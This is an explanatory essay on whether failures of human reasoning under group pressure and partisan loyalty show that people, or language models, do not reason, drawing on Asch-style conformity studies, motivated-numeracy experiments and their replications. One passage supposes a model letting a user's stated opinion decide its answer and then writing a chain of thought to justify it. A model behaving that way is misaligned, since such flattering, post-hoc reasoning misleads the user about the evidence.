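# Do failures of human reasoning under social pressure show that people do not reason, and what follows for machines?

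## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Reasoning is reaching or revising a conclusion because of how well other information supports it. A mechanic who hears a rattle and works out which part has come loose is reasoning, and so is a juror who changes her mind when an alibi is disproved. People who can solve a neutral problem may still get an equivalent one wrong when everyone else in the room has given a wrong answer, or when the right answer would embarrass the political party they support.

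Hardly anyone concludes that people cannot reason because they make mistakes under social pressure. But when a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets an easy question wrong, many commentators conclude that it was never reasoning. The two inferences have much the same form. Both may be justified, neither may be, or some difference between people and machines may justify only one. To decide, we need to clarify what each inference claims and what "reasoning" means in it.

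### The inference about people and about machines

The inference about people has three steps:

1. People fail at some reasoning tasks under social pressure, including tasks that they manage without it.
2. A being that could reason would not fail at those tasks.
3. So people do not reason.

The dispute is over step 2. Step 1 can be tested by experiment, and few psychologists deny that people sometimes fail in this way, though they argue about the size and causes of particular effects. Step 3 follows from the other two, but only for the people who failed. Step 2 assumes that anyone who can reason will do so whatever interferes, and nobody thinks of other abilities like that. A pianist who hits wrong notes because her hands are freezing can still play the piano; philosophers would call her ability masked. A weaker version of step 2 is harder to dismiss. On this version, a being that could reason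 would *usually* not fail at those tasks, so each failure is some evidence that it cannot reason.

The machine version of the argument is about language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Developers start a model from random settings and train it on enormous collections of writing until it predicts well what comes next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this stage pretraining, and describe a later stage, post-training, in which more specific data bring out behaviour such as following instructions. To use the model, someone gives it a prompt, and it continues the text. A persona prompt tells it to answer as a particular person, such as a retired farmer who votes conservative. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one that has learned to write a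 long chain of thought, usually through rewards for correct answers. A harness is the software around the model. It assembles the prompts, calls tools such as a web search, and keeps track of what has happened so far.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the inference about these systems a careful form, which goes here by the name of the robustness argument:

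1. If a model has some cognitive ability, it should perform well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So confidence that the model has the ability should fall, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

They illustrate it with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. The tutor wonders whether she cheated, or memorised the answers to questions he had reused. Either would now explain her earlier successes better than a grasp of arithmetic would. This argument only lowers confidence in the ability, whereas the human version above denies it outright. Less careful critics of machines overlook that difference. Grzankowski and colleagues cite one who took a mishandled riddle to demonstrate that "AI is still at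 the point of pure regurgitation".

A sceptic can apply the careful form of the argument to people and say that their good answers to neutral problems come largely from habit, memory and imitation, and that social pressure exposes how little reasoning lay behind them. This is a serious hypothesis, and much more plausible than the claim that nobody ever reasons.

The parity argument is a reply to the robustness argument. People also fail in these ways, and people reason, so such failures cannot show that a machine does not reason. A standard example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that psychologists do not infer from this that humans are incapable of judging such probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a satirical dialogue, applies the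 sceptic's argument to humans. Iblis, the devil, grants that humans can give correct answers to mathematical problems in controlled situations, but denies that they understand mathematics, because an unfamiliar problem that needs the same function leaves them hopelessly confused. God responds by blaming the architecture. The satire works only if the human and machine failures are alike, which is a separate question.

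### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

"She isn't reasoning" can mean several things. Suppose a town councillor correctly reads a table of accident figures about a road scheme in another country, and then misreads a table with the same numbers about her own party's scheme. An observer might conclude any of the following:

- She never reasons. Her correct reading of the foreign table came from something else, such as a rule of thumb that happened to fit.
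- She reasons only in some conditions. Where her party is involved she stops weighing figures at all.
- She reasons unreliably. She weighed the figures both times and slipped once.
- She reasons, but her conclusions come from elsewhere. Loyalty settled what she would think of the scheme, and she then reasoned her way to a reading of the table that suited it.

Only "she never reasons" denies that she is a reasoner. A single misreading is compatible with all four claims, so the observer needs more tables to tell them apart. If she is merely unreliable, she should misread foreign tables as well, and her errors on domestic ones should sometimes go against her party. If her loyalty determines her conclusions, her errors will favor her party, and she may reach them with some skill, spotting a real flaw in figures she dislikes and overlooking the same flaw in figures she likes. If she has stopped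 weighing figures, changing the numbers in the domestic table should make no difference to her answer. If she never reasoned at all, she should also misread a neutral table designed so that the rule of thumb gives the wrong answer.

The same distinctions apply to a language model, with a user's stated opinion in place of the party. The model's wrong answer might come from a general inability, from a failure that occurs only in conversations with opinionated users, or from an ordinary slip. The user's opinion might also have determined the answer, with the chain of thought supplying an argument for it afterwards.

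### Thin and thick definitions of reasoning

On a thin definition, reasoning is any process that is sensitive to evidential or logical support. Stronger evidence makes the conclusion firmer, and removing a premise the conclusion needed removes the conclusion. It doesn't matter what the process runs on or whether anyone is aware of it. Even a spam filter that rates an email as more likely to be spam when it contains more telltale phrases would count as reasoning, in a small way, and some people take that as proof that the definition leaves something out.

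Philosophers who want more often start from Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*. His example is a man who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the Taking Condition, and it is the thick definition of reasoning. It excludes cases where one thought merely follows another or is caused by it. For example, a habitual depressive may think "I am having so much fun", and this may directly and routinely cause him to think of all the suffering in the world, but he has not inferred the suffering from the fun.

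Boghossian is concerned only with reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, not with automatic processes inside the person. Such reasoning can still be quick, as it is for the man with the wet streets, who barely pauses. The condition also allows the thinker to be wrong. It grew out of a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, whose wording implied that a person who infers always has a justification. Boghossian changed the wording so that bad reasoning would still count as reasoning.

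It is much less clear what "taking" is. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, then young children may not reason, since they may lack those concepts. Yet Boghossian himself describes a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks that his friend would never have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and decides to try the hedge. That looks like reasoning. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, accepts a demanding requirement and applies it to machines. He holds that a robot with no attitudes towards propositions about truth, support and consistency cannot ask itself whether its beliefs fit together, and so cannot reason.

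In a later paper, *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), Boghossian describes the most explicit kind of reasoning. The thinker considers something he believes, asks what follows from it, identifies a further claim that does, checks whether that claim is plausible, and only then accepts it. Boghossian concedes that this is not the most common type of reasoning, but he thinks it is less rare than is now often supposed. Anyone who stopped before the 2016 American election to ask whether the evidence really ruled out a Trump victory was reasoning this way. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require less than this deliberate examination of one's premises, but more than the spam filter has. For them, the core of inference is a transition between language-like mental representations that follows a rule built into the architecture of the mind. Such a transition already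 involves an implicit kind of taking, and explicit taking is a richer addition.

The thick definition makes both sceptical conclusions easier to reach. Much everyday human thinking is too automatic to meet it, so fewer of people's good answers count against the claim that they seldom reason. The conclusion about machines follows almost immediately, because critics can deny that a model consciously takes anything to support anything. But the errors then add no support to either conclusion. Critics could deny the same thing of a model that made no errors, and a person who makes an awful mistake under pressure may still have fully met the Taking Condition.

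The thin definition makes the failures relevant, because an answer that doesn't change when the evidence changes is a sign of insensitivity to support. It also makes the successes relevant, so "never reasons" is very hard to establish for any person or machine whose answers follow the evidence across a wide range of new problems. An argument cannot fairly hold people to the thin definition and machines to the thick one. The parity argument is open to the same objection if "people reason" is true in the thick sense but the conclusion about machines concerns only the thin sense.

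### Competence and performance

Much of the case against step 2 rests on a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, which Chomsky attributed to conditions unrelated to grammar, such as limited memory, distraction and shifts of attention. He held that performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker free of these conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone gives the example of a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows the past tense of "swim".

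Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without the word "knowledge", which some readers would refuse to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. A student who knows the material may fail an exam from anxiety, and a student who knows nothing may pass by cheating. The anxiety is an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the ability being tested that lowers performance.

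Millière and Rathkopf say that psychologists who study people keep both students in mind, while researchers who study language models think almost exclusively of the cheat. They suspect a bias in favour of humans. The researchers do have some reason for their suspicion, though, because a model has processed so much text that the exam questions may well have been in it, which is a smaller worry with most human subjects.

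Some failures do show that an ability is missing, and the distinction would be worthless if it could excuse them all. English speakers who know no Mandarin fail to understand it because they lack the competence. Firestone describes how psychologists tell the two kinds of failure apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity, so experimenters showed them puppet shows instead. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as though surprised. The same method has also confirmed a difference in competence between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired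 the syntax.

This is harder to apply to reasoning than to grammar. A short memory is clearly not part of a person's knowledge of grammar, but it is less clear that loyalty to a party is separate from the ability to reason. Loyalty may change how a person responds to evidence, which is what the thin definition describes. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the general problem of how finely to define a mental capacity. People typically feel discomfort when they encounter evidence against their beliefs, and a theorist who makes that discomfort part of the definition of belief will deny that a system without it has beliefs. Similarly, a theorist who makes steadiness under pressure part of reasoning will find less reasoning than one who treats it as part of courage.

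### What counts as a social or tribal condition

A condition is called social or tribal here when it gives the subject a reason to prefer one answer, and that reason concerns other people rather than the problem itself. Hard arithmetic, a short deadline and confusing wording can all cause mistakes, but they don't give the subject that kind of reason.

One such condition is a unanimous majority, where everyone else has answered before the subject and they all agree. Another is a partisan stake, where one answer fits what the subject's political side believes and giving the other would feel disloyal. This pressure can work even when the subject is alone. A third is an audience, whose members may have no view of their own but will see the answer and may think less of the person who gives it. A language model can encounter these conditions only as text. The prompt may include a statement that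 five other agents chose B, assign the model a partisan persona, or come from a user who makes his opinion plain.

Pressure from a majority is the difficult case to interpret, because other people's answers are also evidence. A driver who reads a distant road sign as "Exit 15" and changes her mind when four passengers all read "Exit 16" may be reasoning well, on either definition. If she changes her answer only to avoid an argument, she is conforming, but her behaviour looks the same. Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity by choosing questions so easy that subjects should trust their own eyes over the group, although several confident people disagreeing is still some reason to look again.

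## How does human reasoning fail under group pressure and partisan loyalty?

The psychologist Solomon Asch used this kind of easy question in his experiments in the United States in the 1950s. He showed a group one line next to three others and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of the three was the same length. Only one person in the group was a real subject. The other six to eight were confederates working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The subject answered after hearing nearly all of them.

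Asch's 123 subjects answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials, according to Franzen and Mader (2023) in *The power of social influence*. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, report that 75% of subjects went along with the group at least once. Popular accounts tend to use the second figure, which makes people sound more pliable than they were, since subjects gave the right answer nearly two-thirds of the time even with everyone else in the room against them.

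Asch's error rate was also higher than the average in later replications. Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. Most of the subjects were male students at American universities, which left some doubt about whether other people would conform in the same way, or whether people still would today.

### The experiment in Bern

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in the spring of 2021, with 210 subjects. Each subject sat in a row with five confederates and answered fifth. The confederates gave the wrong answer on six of the ten trials. The researchers left eight people out of the analysis, most of whom had failed an attention check or seen through the set-up.

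When the confederates were right, almost no subject made a mistake, so the lines can't have been very hard to judge. When the confederates were wrong, subjects on a flat fee gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. The rate varied from 10% on one trial to 47% on another.

The other half of the subjects earned an extra Swiss franc for every correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. Over the six critical trials, they averaged 1.47 wrong answers per person, compared with 1.97 for the unpaid subjects. A franc is a small reward, and a larger one might have reduced errors further. But if the unpaid subjects had conformed only because nothing depended on their answers, even a small payment should have reduced errors more than it did.

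Payment doesn't always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which Baron and colleagues gave 90 people eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up. Each person was joined by two confederates who gave the same wrong answer. The chance of a $20 prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense if people were using the others' answers as evidence, like the driver with the distant road sign.

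Franzen and Mader also gave their subjects a short intelligence test of six puzzles about patterns of symbols. Across the whole sample, scores were not significantly related to how often people conformed. A test this short is crude, but if people conformed mainly because they couldn't work out the answer, we would expect the better puzzle-solvers to have conformed noticeably less.

After judging the lines, the same subjects answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again aloud among confederates, who followed one of two opposite scripts. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap between the two scripts across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

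Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and remark on how close it is to the 33% found with lines. The closeness is probably a coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The 33% is an error rate, but there is no correct answer about the proper power of trade unions, so the 38% is the difference between the answers of two groups whom the confederates had pushed in opposite directions. No group in Bern answered the questions alone, so the experiment can't show how far either group moved. A much older study by Crutchfield included that comparison. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, while 58% of 50 people agreed under group pressure.

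These experiments measure what people announce. A subject may say "two" while seeing that line three is the match. Capuano and Chekroun list several experiments in which people conformed more when they answered in public than in private, including one that used Asch's method and one about the use of torture. In such cases, some of the wrong answers didn't reflect wrong beliefs. Others probably did, since in the torture experiment the majority still influenced the opinions people gave afterwards. Matching lines by eye also involves very little reasoning, even on the thin definition. Asch's results are good evidence that people will sometimes publicly deny what they can see, but much weaker evidence about how pressure affects inference.

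### A table about a skin cream

To find out what loyalty does to an inference, an experimenter needs a problem that takes some reasoning, has a right answer, and can be made political without changing anything else. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, built one out of four numbers. They told some of their subjects about a new cream for skin rashes. Researchers had supposedly given it to one group of patients and not to another, and had counted after two weeks how many in each group were better or worse:

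| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The subjects then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

According to Kahan and colleagues, most people take one of two shortcuts with a table like this. Some look only at the top row and see that most people who used the cream got better (223 versus 75). Others look only at the left column and see that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 versus 107). Both observations are true, and both suggest that the cream works.

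The people who used the cream did worse than those who went without it. Of the 298 people in the top row, who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better. Of the 128 in the bottom row, who did not, 107 (83.6%) got better. At that rate, about 249 of the cream users would have got better.

Each shortcut leaves out something needed to answer the question. Comparing 223 with 75 doesn't account for the rashes that clear up without treatment, as rashes often do, which is why there is an untreated group. Comparing 223 with 107 doesn't account for the sizes of the groups. More than twice as many people used the cream, so more of them would recover even if the cream had no effect. Proportions solve both problems because they compare the two groups and adjust for their sizes.

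Kahan and colleagues made a second version by swapping the two column headings and leaving the numbers in place. In this version, 223 people had got worse, and the correct answer was that the cream helped. Subjects therefore couldn't do well across both versions by following a general liking or distaste for new medicines.

### The same numbers about a gun ban

The political versions used the same four numbers. The rows were now cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that hadn't, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had gone down or up. In one version the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, and in the other that it increased it. Each of the 1,111 American adults in the study saw only one of the four versions.

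Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why the public stays divided over factual questions such as the causes of climate change. One is that people don't understand science well enough. If so, people who are better with numbers should disagree less when they see the same figures. The other is identity-protective cognition. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime, but she may lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them, so she has good reason to interpret the evidence as they do. On this view, people who are better with numbers will be better at finding an interpretation that supports their group's view. Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections.

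The subjects also answered nine word problems that tested their numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully.

The task was very hard. Across all four versions, 59% of subjects got it wrong, which is worse than chance. Even on the skin cream, only 48% of those in the upper half of the numeracy scores were right. Most subjects therefore did badly on both the cream and guns. Only the most numerate group, roughly the top tenth, reasoned well about the cream and badly about guns, with 75% right on the cream and 57% on guns. Nobody saw both versions, so these figures compare different people.

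Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well on the cream problem. On the gun problem, liberals did better when the figures favoured the ban, and conservatives did better when the figures went against it. Kahan and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that partisans who got three numeracy problems right were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the figures supported their side than when the figures contradicted it. For partisans who got seven right, the gap was 45 points.

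The study became famous for its claim that the most numerate people polarised the most. Their extra 20 points of polarisation came almost entirely from cases where the correct answer suited their politics. A highly numerate conservative was 21 points more likely than a less numerate one to read the figures correctly when they went against the ban, but only 3 points more likely when they favoured it, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

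Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that everyone starts with a shortcut. If the shortcut gives an answer that suits a person's side, she stops there, however good she is with numbers. If the answer is unwelcome, she looks harder, and if she is numerate she works out the proportions and finds the correct answer, which in that case is the one she was hoping for. Less numerate people also look harder but don't find the correct answer.

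Some evidence suggests that people weren't simply choosing their party's answer. If they had been, the less numerate would have done as well as the highly numerate whenever the party's answer was correct, but they did worse. In terms of the councillor in the earlier example, these people were still weighing figures.

However, the estimate of 20 points of extra polarisation was imprecise. The margin was 16 points either way, so the true figure could have been as low as 4, and the result needs to be repeated.

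### Which part of the result has held up?

The experiment produced two findings that people often conflate. The first is that partisans make more mistakes when the right answer is bad for their side. The second is that numeracy makes this worse. Neither finding depends on the other, and they have held up very differently.

In an early attempt at replication, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) tested 55 people, nearly all of them liberals. They found motivated reasoning in general but no numeracy effect, and reported that they had failed to replicate the original. Kahan objected in emails that the statistician Andrew Gelman later published on his blog. Kahan argued that a study with so few people, and so little spread in their politics and numeracy, wasn't suited to testing his result. He also said that casual readers would see "failed to replicate"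 in the abstract and never learn how different the two studies were. Sloman answered that each subject had done more tasks than in the original, and that the results showed a systematic pattern in the opposite direction, which a small sample doesn't explain. Gelman agreed with Kahan about the word "replicate". Kahan and Peters then reported a successful replication with 1,596 people.

The complaint about the sample was fair for that study, but it has become less useful as samples have grown.

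Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, moved the task to Europe and changed the topic to immigration. Their 746 participants, most of them British, read figures on whether a stricter entry policy made recent immigrants more or less radical. Partisanship had a modest effect on accuracy. People with egalitarian views, for instance, became less accurate when the figures showed that the strict policy worked. The researchers found no sign that numeracy increased this effect. Their result is weaker evidence against the original study than it looks, because they had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, and because every participant first spent ten minutes researching the topic online.

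Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, with 3,000 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that the test found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, meaning the gap between the parties didn't consistently widen as numeracy rose.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) answered the complaint most directly. The original researchers had argued that a proper test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel designed for that and checked with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. They tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, each on one of five topics: gun control, health care,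 illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The table used the same numbers as the original study.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side. More numerate people were also more likely to be right, and numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome, with an estimated interaction of almost exactly zero. On gun control, the original topic, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was larger among people with below-average numeracy (19 points) than among the rest (2 points), though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

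Reviewers of this literature disagree about how many replications have succeeded. In 2020, Connor and colleagues counted four successes, including the one by Kahan and Peters. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results, including the one by Persson and colleagues. The counts differ partly because "replicated" can refer to either the partisan gap or the numeracy effect. A study that finds only the gap, as Connor's did, can therefore count as a success or a failure.

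The numeracy effect is in serious doubt. It may exist for some topics or populations, but the best test of it so far found nothing. The partisan gap has held up reasonably well across several samples and topics, and it doesn't seem to be confined to one side. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined a 2022 study by Guay and Johnston, note that the study found little evidence that either liberals or conservatives are more prone to it. One exception is a study in which 1,500 Americans interpreted figures about COVID-19 measures such as lockdowns and face masks, where Republicans and Democrats showed no such gap. The 9-point gap is also much smaller than the original 25 and 45 points, although it is an average over everyone, while the original figures came from a model of fairly committed partisans.

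The failure of the numeracy effect matters to the question of whether people reason. If the effect were real, reasoning would be least trustworthy in the people who are best at it. The later results suggest instead that skill with numbers helps everyone read the table, while partisan loyalty makes them somewhat less accurate.

### Valid arguments with unwelcome conclusions

A table of counts tests arithmetic as well as inference. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, used syllogisms, which need no arithmetic. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Whether the premises are in fact true makes no difference. Here is an argument of the kind in question:

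- Any law that makes it harder for citizens to vote is unjust.
- Laws that require photo identification at the polls make it harder for citizens to vote.
- So laws that require photo identification at the polls are unjust.

This argument is valid, because if every law that makes voting harder is unjust, and identification laws make voting harder, then identification laws must be unjust. A conservative who supports identification laws can reasonably reject either premise, by denying that such laws make voting harder or by arguing that some obstacles to voting are fair. He can't reasonably accept both premises and deny that the conclusion follows. But someone who is sure that the conclusion is false may feel that the logic must be wrong, and call the argument invalid.

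Liberals have the opposite problem with a slightly different argument: all unjust laws make life harder for somebody, and identification laws make life harder for somebody, so identification laws are unjust. This is invalid for the same reason as arguing that all dogs have four legs, and cats have four legs, so cats are dogs. A liberal who already agrees with the conclusion is less likely to notice the flaw.

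Gampa and colleagues found that both liberals and conservatives often failed to recognise valid arguments against their own views and often accepted invalid arguments that supported them. As a result, each group was better at finding the flaws in the other's bad arguments.

The second half of that result is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans can't reason about politics. A conservative who correctly explains what is wrong with a bad liberal argument is using logic on a political topic, though he uses it more on one side's arguments than on the other's. It is less clear that loyalty causes this difference. People make the same kind of mistake about subjects unrelated to politics, and will accept that roses are flowers because flowers need water and roses need water. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is a content effect, meaning that accuracy changes with what a problem is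 about even when its logical form stays the same. The political cases may just be belief bias among people with different beliefs.

### Does the partisan gap need a motive?

The same doubt applies to the gun table. Democrats and Republicans differ in their loyalties but also in their beliefs about whether gun bans work, and beliefs affect how people treat new evidence even when they have no stake in the answer. For example, a woman who sees a thermometer reading of 35°C during a snowstorm decides that the thermometer is broken because she already knows it is cold, not because she is protecting her identity.

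Tappin, Pennycook and Rand developed this objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, which appeared online in 2020. A numerical example shows how it could work. Suppose Ann and Bob both glance at the gun table and get the impression that crime rose under the ban. Both know that they misread such tables about four times in ten. Before looking, Ann put the chance that the study would favour the ban at 80%, and Bob put it at 20%.

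Either crime rose and Ann read the table correctly, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or crime fell and she misread it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance that crime rose is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%, so she concludes that she probably misread the table and answers that crime fell. For Bob, the same calculation gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%, and he answers that crime rose. They give opposite answers even though they looked at the same table, had the same impression of it, followed the same rule of probability, and didn't want either answer to be true.

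An experimenter could fairly reply that the question was about what the table shows, and that Ann should have set her expectations aside and done the division. She was careless not to do so, but carelessness is a different fault from motivated reasoning.

If Ann misreads such tables only one time in ten, the calculated chance that crime really rose goes up to 69%, and she gives the same answer as Bob. So on this simple account, people who are better with numbers should disagree less. The gun-control result in Stagnaro and colleagues fits this prediction, but the original numeracy effect runs the opposite way. Explaining the original effect without motives requires the further assumption that people who score well on reasoning tests also rely more heavily on what they already believe. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand propose this explanation.

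The original data show signs that prior belief also affected the results. Subjects did about 26 points better when the figures showed crime rising under the ban, whatever their politics. Party loyalty can't explain this effect, because both parties share it. Kahan and colleagues, who had not expected it, suggest that many people on both sides already doubted that a ban would work.

Yu and Opfer measured prior beliefs directly by asking 1,000 American adults beforehand what effect they expected a gun ban or a skin cream to have. Numeracy widened the gap between people with different expectations, for both the skin cream and guns, but not the gap between people with different politics. People don't risk losing friends over their view of a skin cream, so this looks like good evidence for the prior-belief explanation. It should be treated with caution, though, because the analysis was not part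 of the original plan and the averages are strange. On the skin cream, people were right only 37% of the time when the figures matched their expectations and 61% of the time when they didn't, which neither explanation predicts.

The larger study by Stagnaro and colleagues gives the prior-belief explanation less support. Whether the correct answer agreed with what a person already believed about the topic made a difference of about 6 points, but controlling for this only reduced the effect of political identity from 9.3 points to 8.1. Taken at face value, this means that prior belief doesn't explain most of the partisan gap. However, a few survey questions measure someone's beliefs only roughly, and whatever they miss will tend to show up as an effect of party. Loyalty and prior belief probably both contribute, but we can't tell from the present evidence how much each does.

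In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer and Spectre (2024) try to reconstruct how motivated reasoning, as Kahan himself understands it, would produce the numeracy effect. For example, a numerate Democrat sees a table that at first glance seems to show that the ban increased crime. She doesn't like this, so she looks again, works out the proportions, and finds that the ban reduced crime. Her dislike of the first answer made her do the calculation but did not influence the result, and her correct conclusion rests on the figures. Her numerate Republican neighbour sees the same table, likes what it seems to show, and stops. He made a mistake by not reasoning any further, but he did not twist the evidence to fit.

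Both of them were biased about when to make an effort, and over many tables that would leave each of them with a lopsided set of beliefs. The phrase "motivated reasoning" usually suggests a different fault, in which loyalty distorts how someone weighs the evidence. A clear case would be a partisan who does the division, gets 75% and 84%, and still reads the table the wrong way round. The experiments recorded only the final answers, so we can't tell that person from one who never did the division.

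## Does sound reasoning return when the pressure or the motive changes?

A partisan's answer doesn't show whether she could have given a different one, but an experimenter can test this by changing what the partisan stands to gain. If a Republican misreads the gun table when nothing depends on her answer but would read it correctly for ten dollars, she had the skill. Loyalty or indifference kept her from using it, much as clumsy hands kept Firestone's babies from showing what they knew about gravity. If she would still misread it when offered ten thousand dollars for the right answer, either her loyalty is very strong or it was never the obstacle.

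It is hard to test someone on the same table twice, because they would remember it. Most researchers therefore pay one random group and not another, which lets them estimate how many people return to sound reasoning but not which ones. Franzen and Mader ran this kind of test in Bern, where offering a franc reduced errors by about a quarter.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, wanted to know whether Democrats like these had the facts wrong or just didn't want to say something nice about a Republican president.

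The researchers surveyed 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, while George W. Bush was president. They asked for figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance, and set a time limit that made the answers hard to look up. In 2004 a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer, and in 2008 the reward was $2.

The researchers measured bias by the direction of people's mistakes, because someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate should guess too high about as often as too low. Unpaid partisans made mistakes that flattered their own side on 39.6% of questions and mistakes that went against it on 28.1%, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. Paying partisans a dollar or two cut the difference to 6.1 points, which removed almost half of the bias. The estimate is rough, with a margin of about 5 points either way.

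In 2008 a third group received no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to be accurate. Their bias fell about as much as the paid group's. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat a factual question as a request for their opinion unless told otherwise.

Neither the money nor the message had any effect on people who knew little about politics. Among unpaid subjects, those who knew more were more biased, as in the disputed finding about numeracy, but that pattern disappeared when subjects had an incentive. We should expect this if incentives bring out knowledge that people already have, since a $2 payment can't help someone recall a figure she never learned.

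Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people for answering "don't know" as well as for answering correctly. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 33 cents, someone with no idea which of four options is right can expect only 25 cents from guessing, so she does better to admit it. Small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They also showed that people often recognise their own ignorance, which ordinary surveys don't detect. An unpaid Democrat who says that unemployment rose under a Republican may have no idea and be guessing in the direction she likes, rather than lying or misinformed.

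Payment also changes how people judge news. In four experiments that began in late 2020, psychologists asked 3,364 Americans which of a set of real headlines, half true and half false, were accurate. Some subjects could earn up to a dollar for getting nearly all of them right. In the first experiment, unpaid subjects believed 38% of the true headlines that were awkward for their own side, and paid subjects believed 52%. Across the experiments, payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%. It did not reliably make people more sceptical of false headlines, including those that suited their own side.

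The second experiment also paid some subjects for predicting which headlines their own party would like, and this made them slightly worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

Paid subjects might be guessing what the fact-checkers think rather than saying what they believe. The fourth experiment gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole effect of payment. In it, a short text about the value of accuracy, without payment, raised belief in awkward true headlines from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for payment.

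### Did they believe their first answers?

Political scientists call it expressive responding when a subject knows the truth but gives her party's answer anyway. In that case her reasoning didn't fail. The clearest example is probably an experiment by Schaffner and Luks (2018), who showed people photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was bigger. Donald Trump's was plainly smaller, but his supporters were more likely than others to pick it. Answering takes no knowledge and almost no inference, so it's hard to believe that all of them saw a bigger crowd. Some were probably denying what they could see, as Asch's subjects did, though they answered alone.

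Most partisan errors don't seem to be like this. If they were, the experiments on partisanship would tell us little about reasoning. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a reanalysis by the political scientist Matthew Graham of 242 survey questions from 44 studies. A quarter is well below the half that Prior and colleagues removed on economic questions, and it leaves most of the bias in place.

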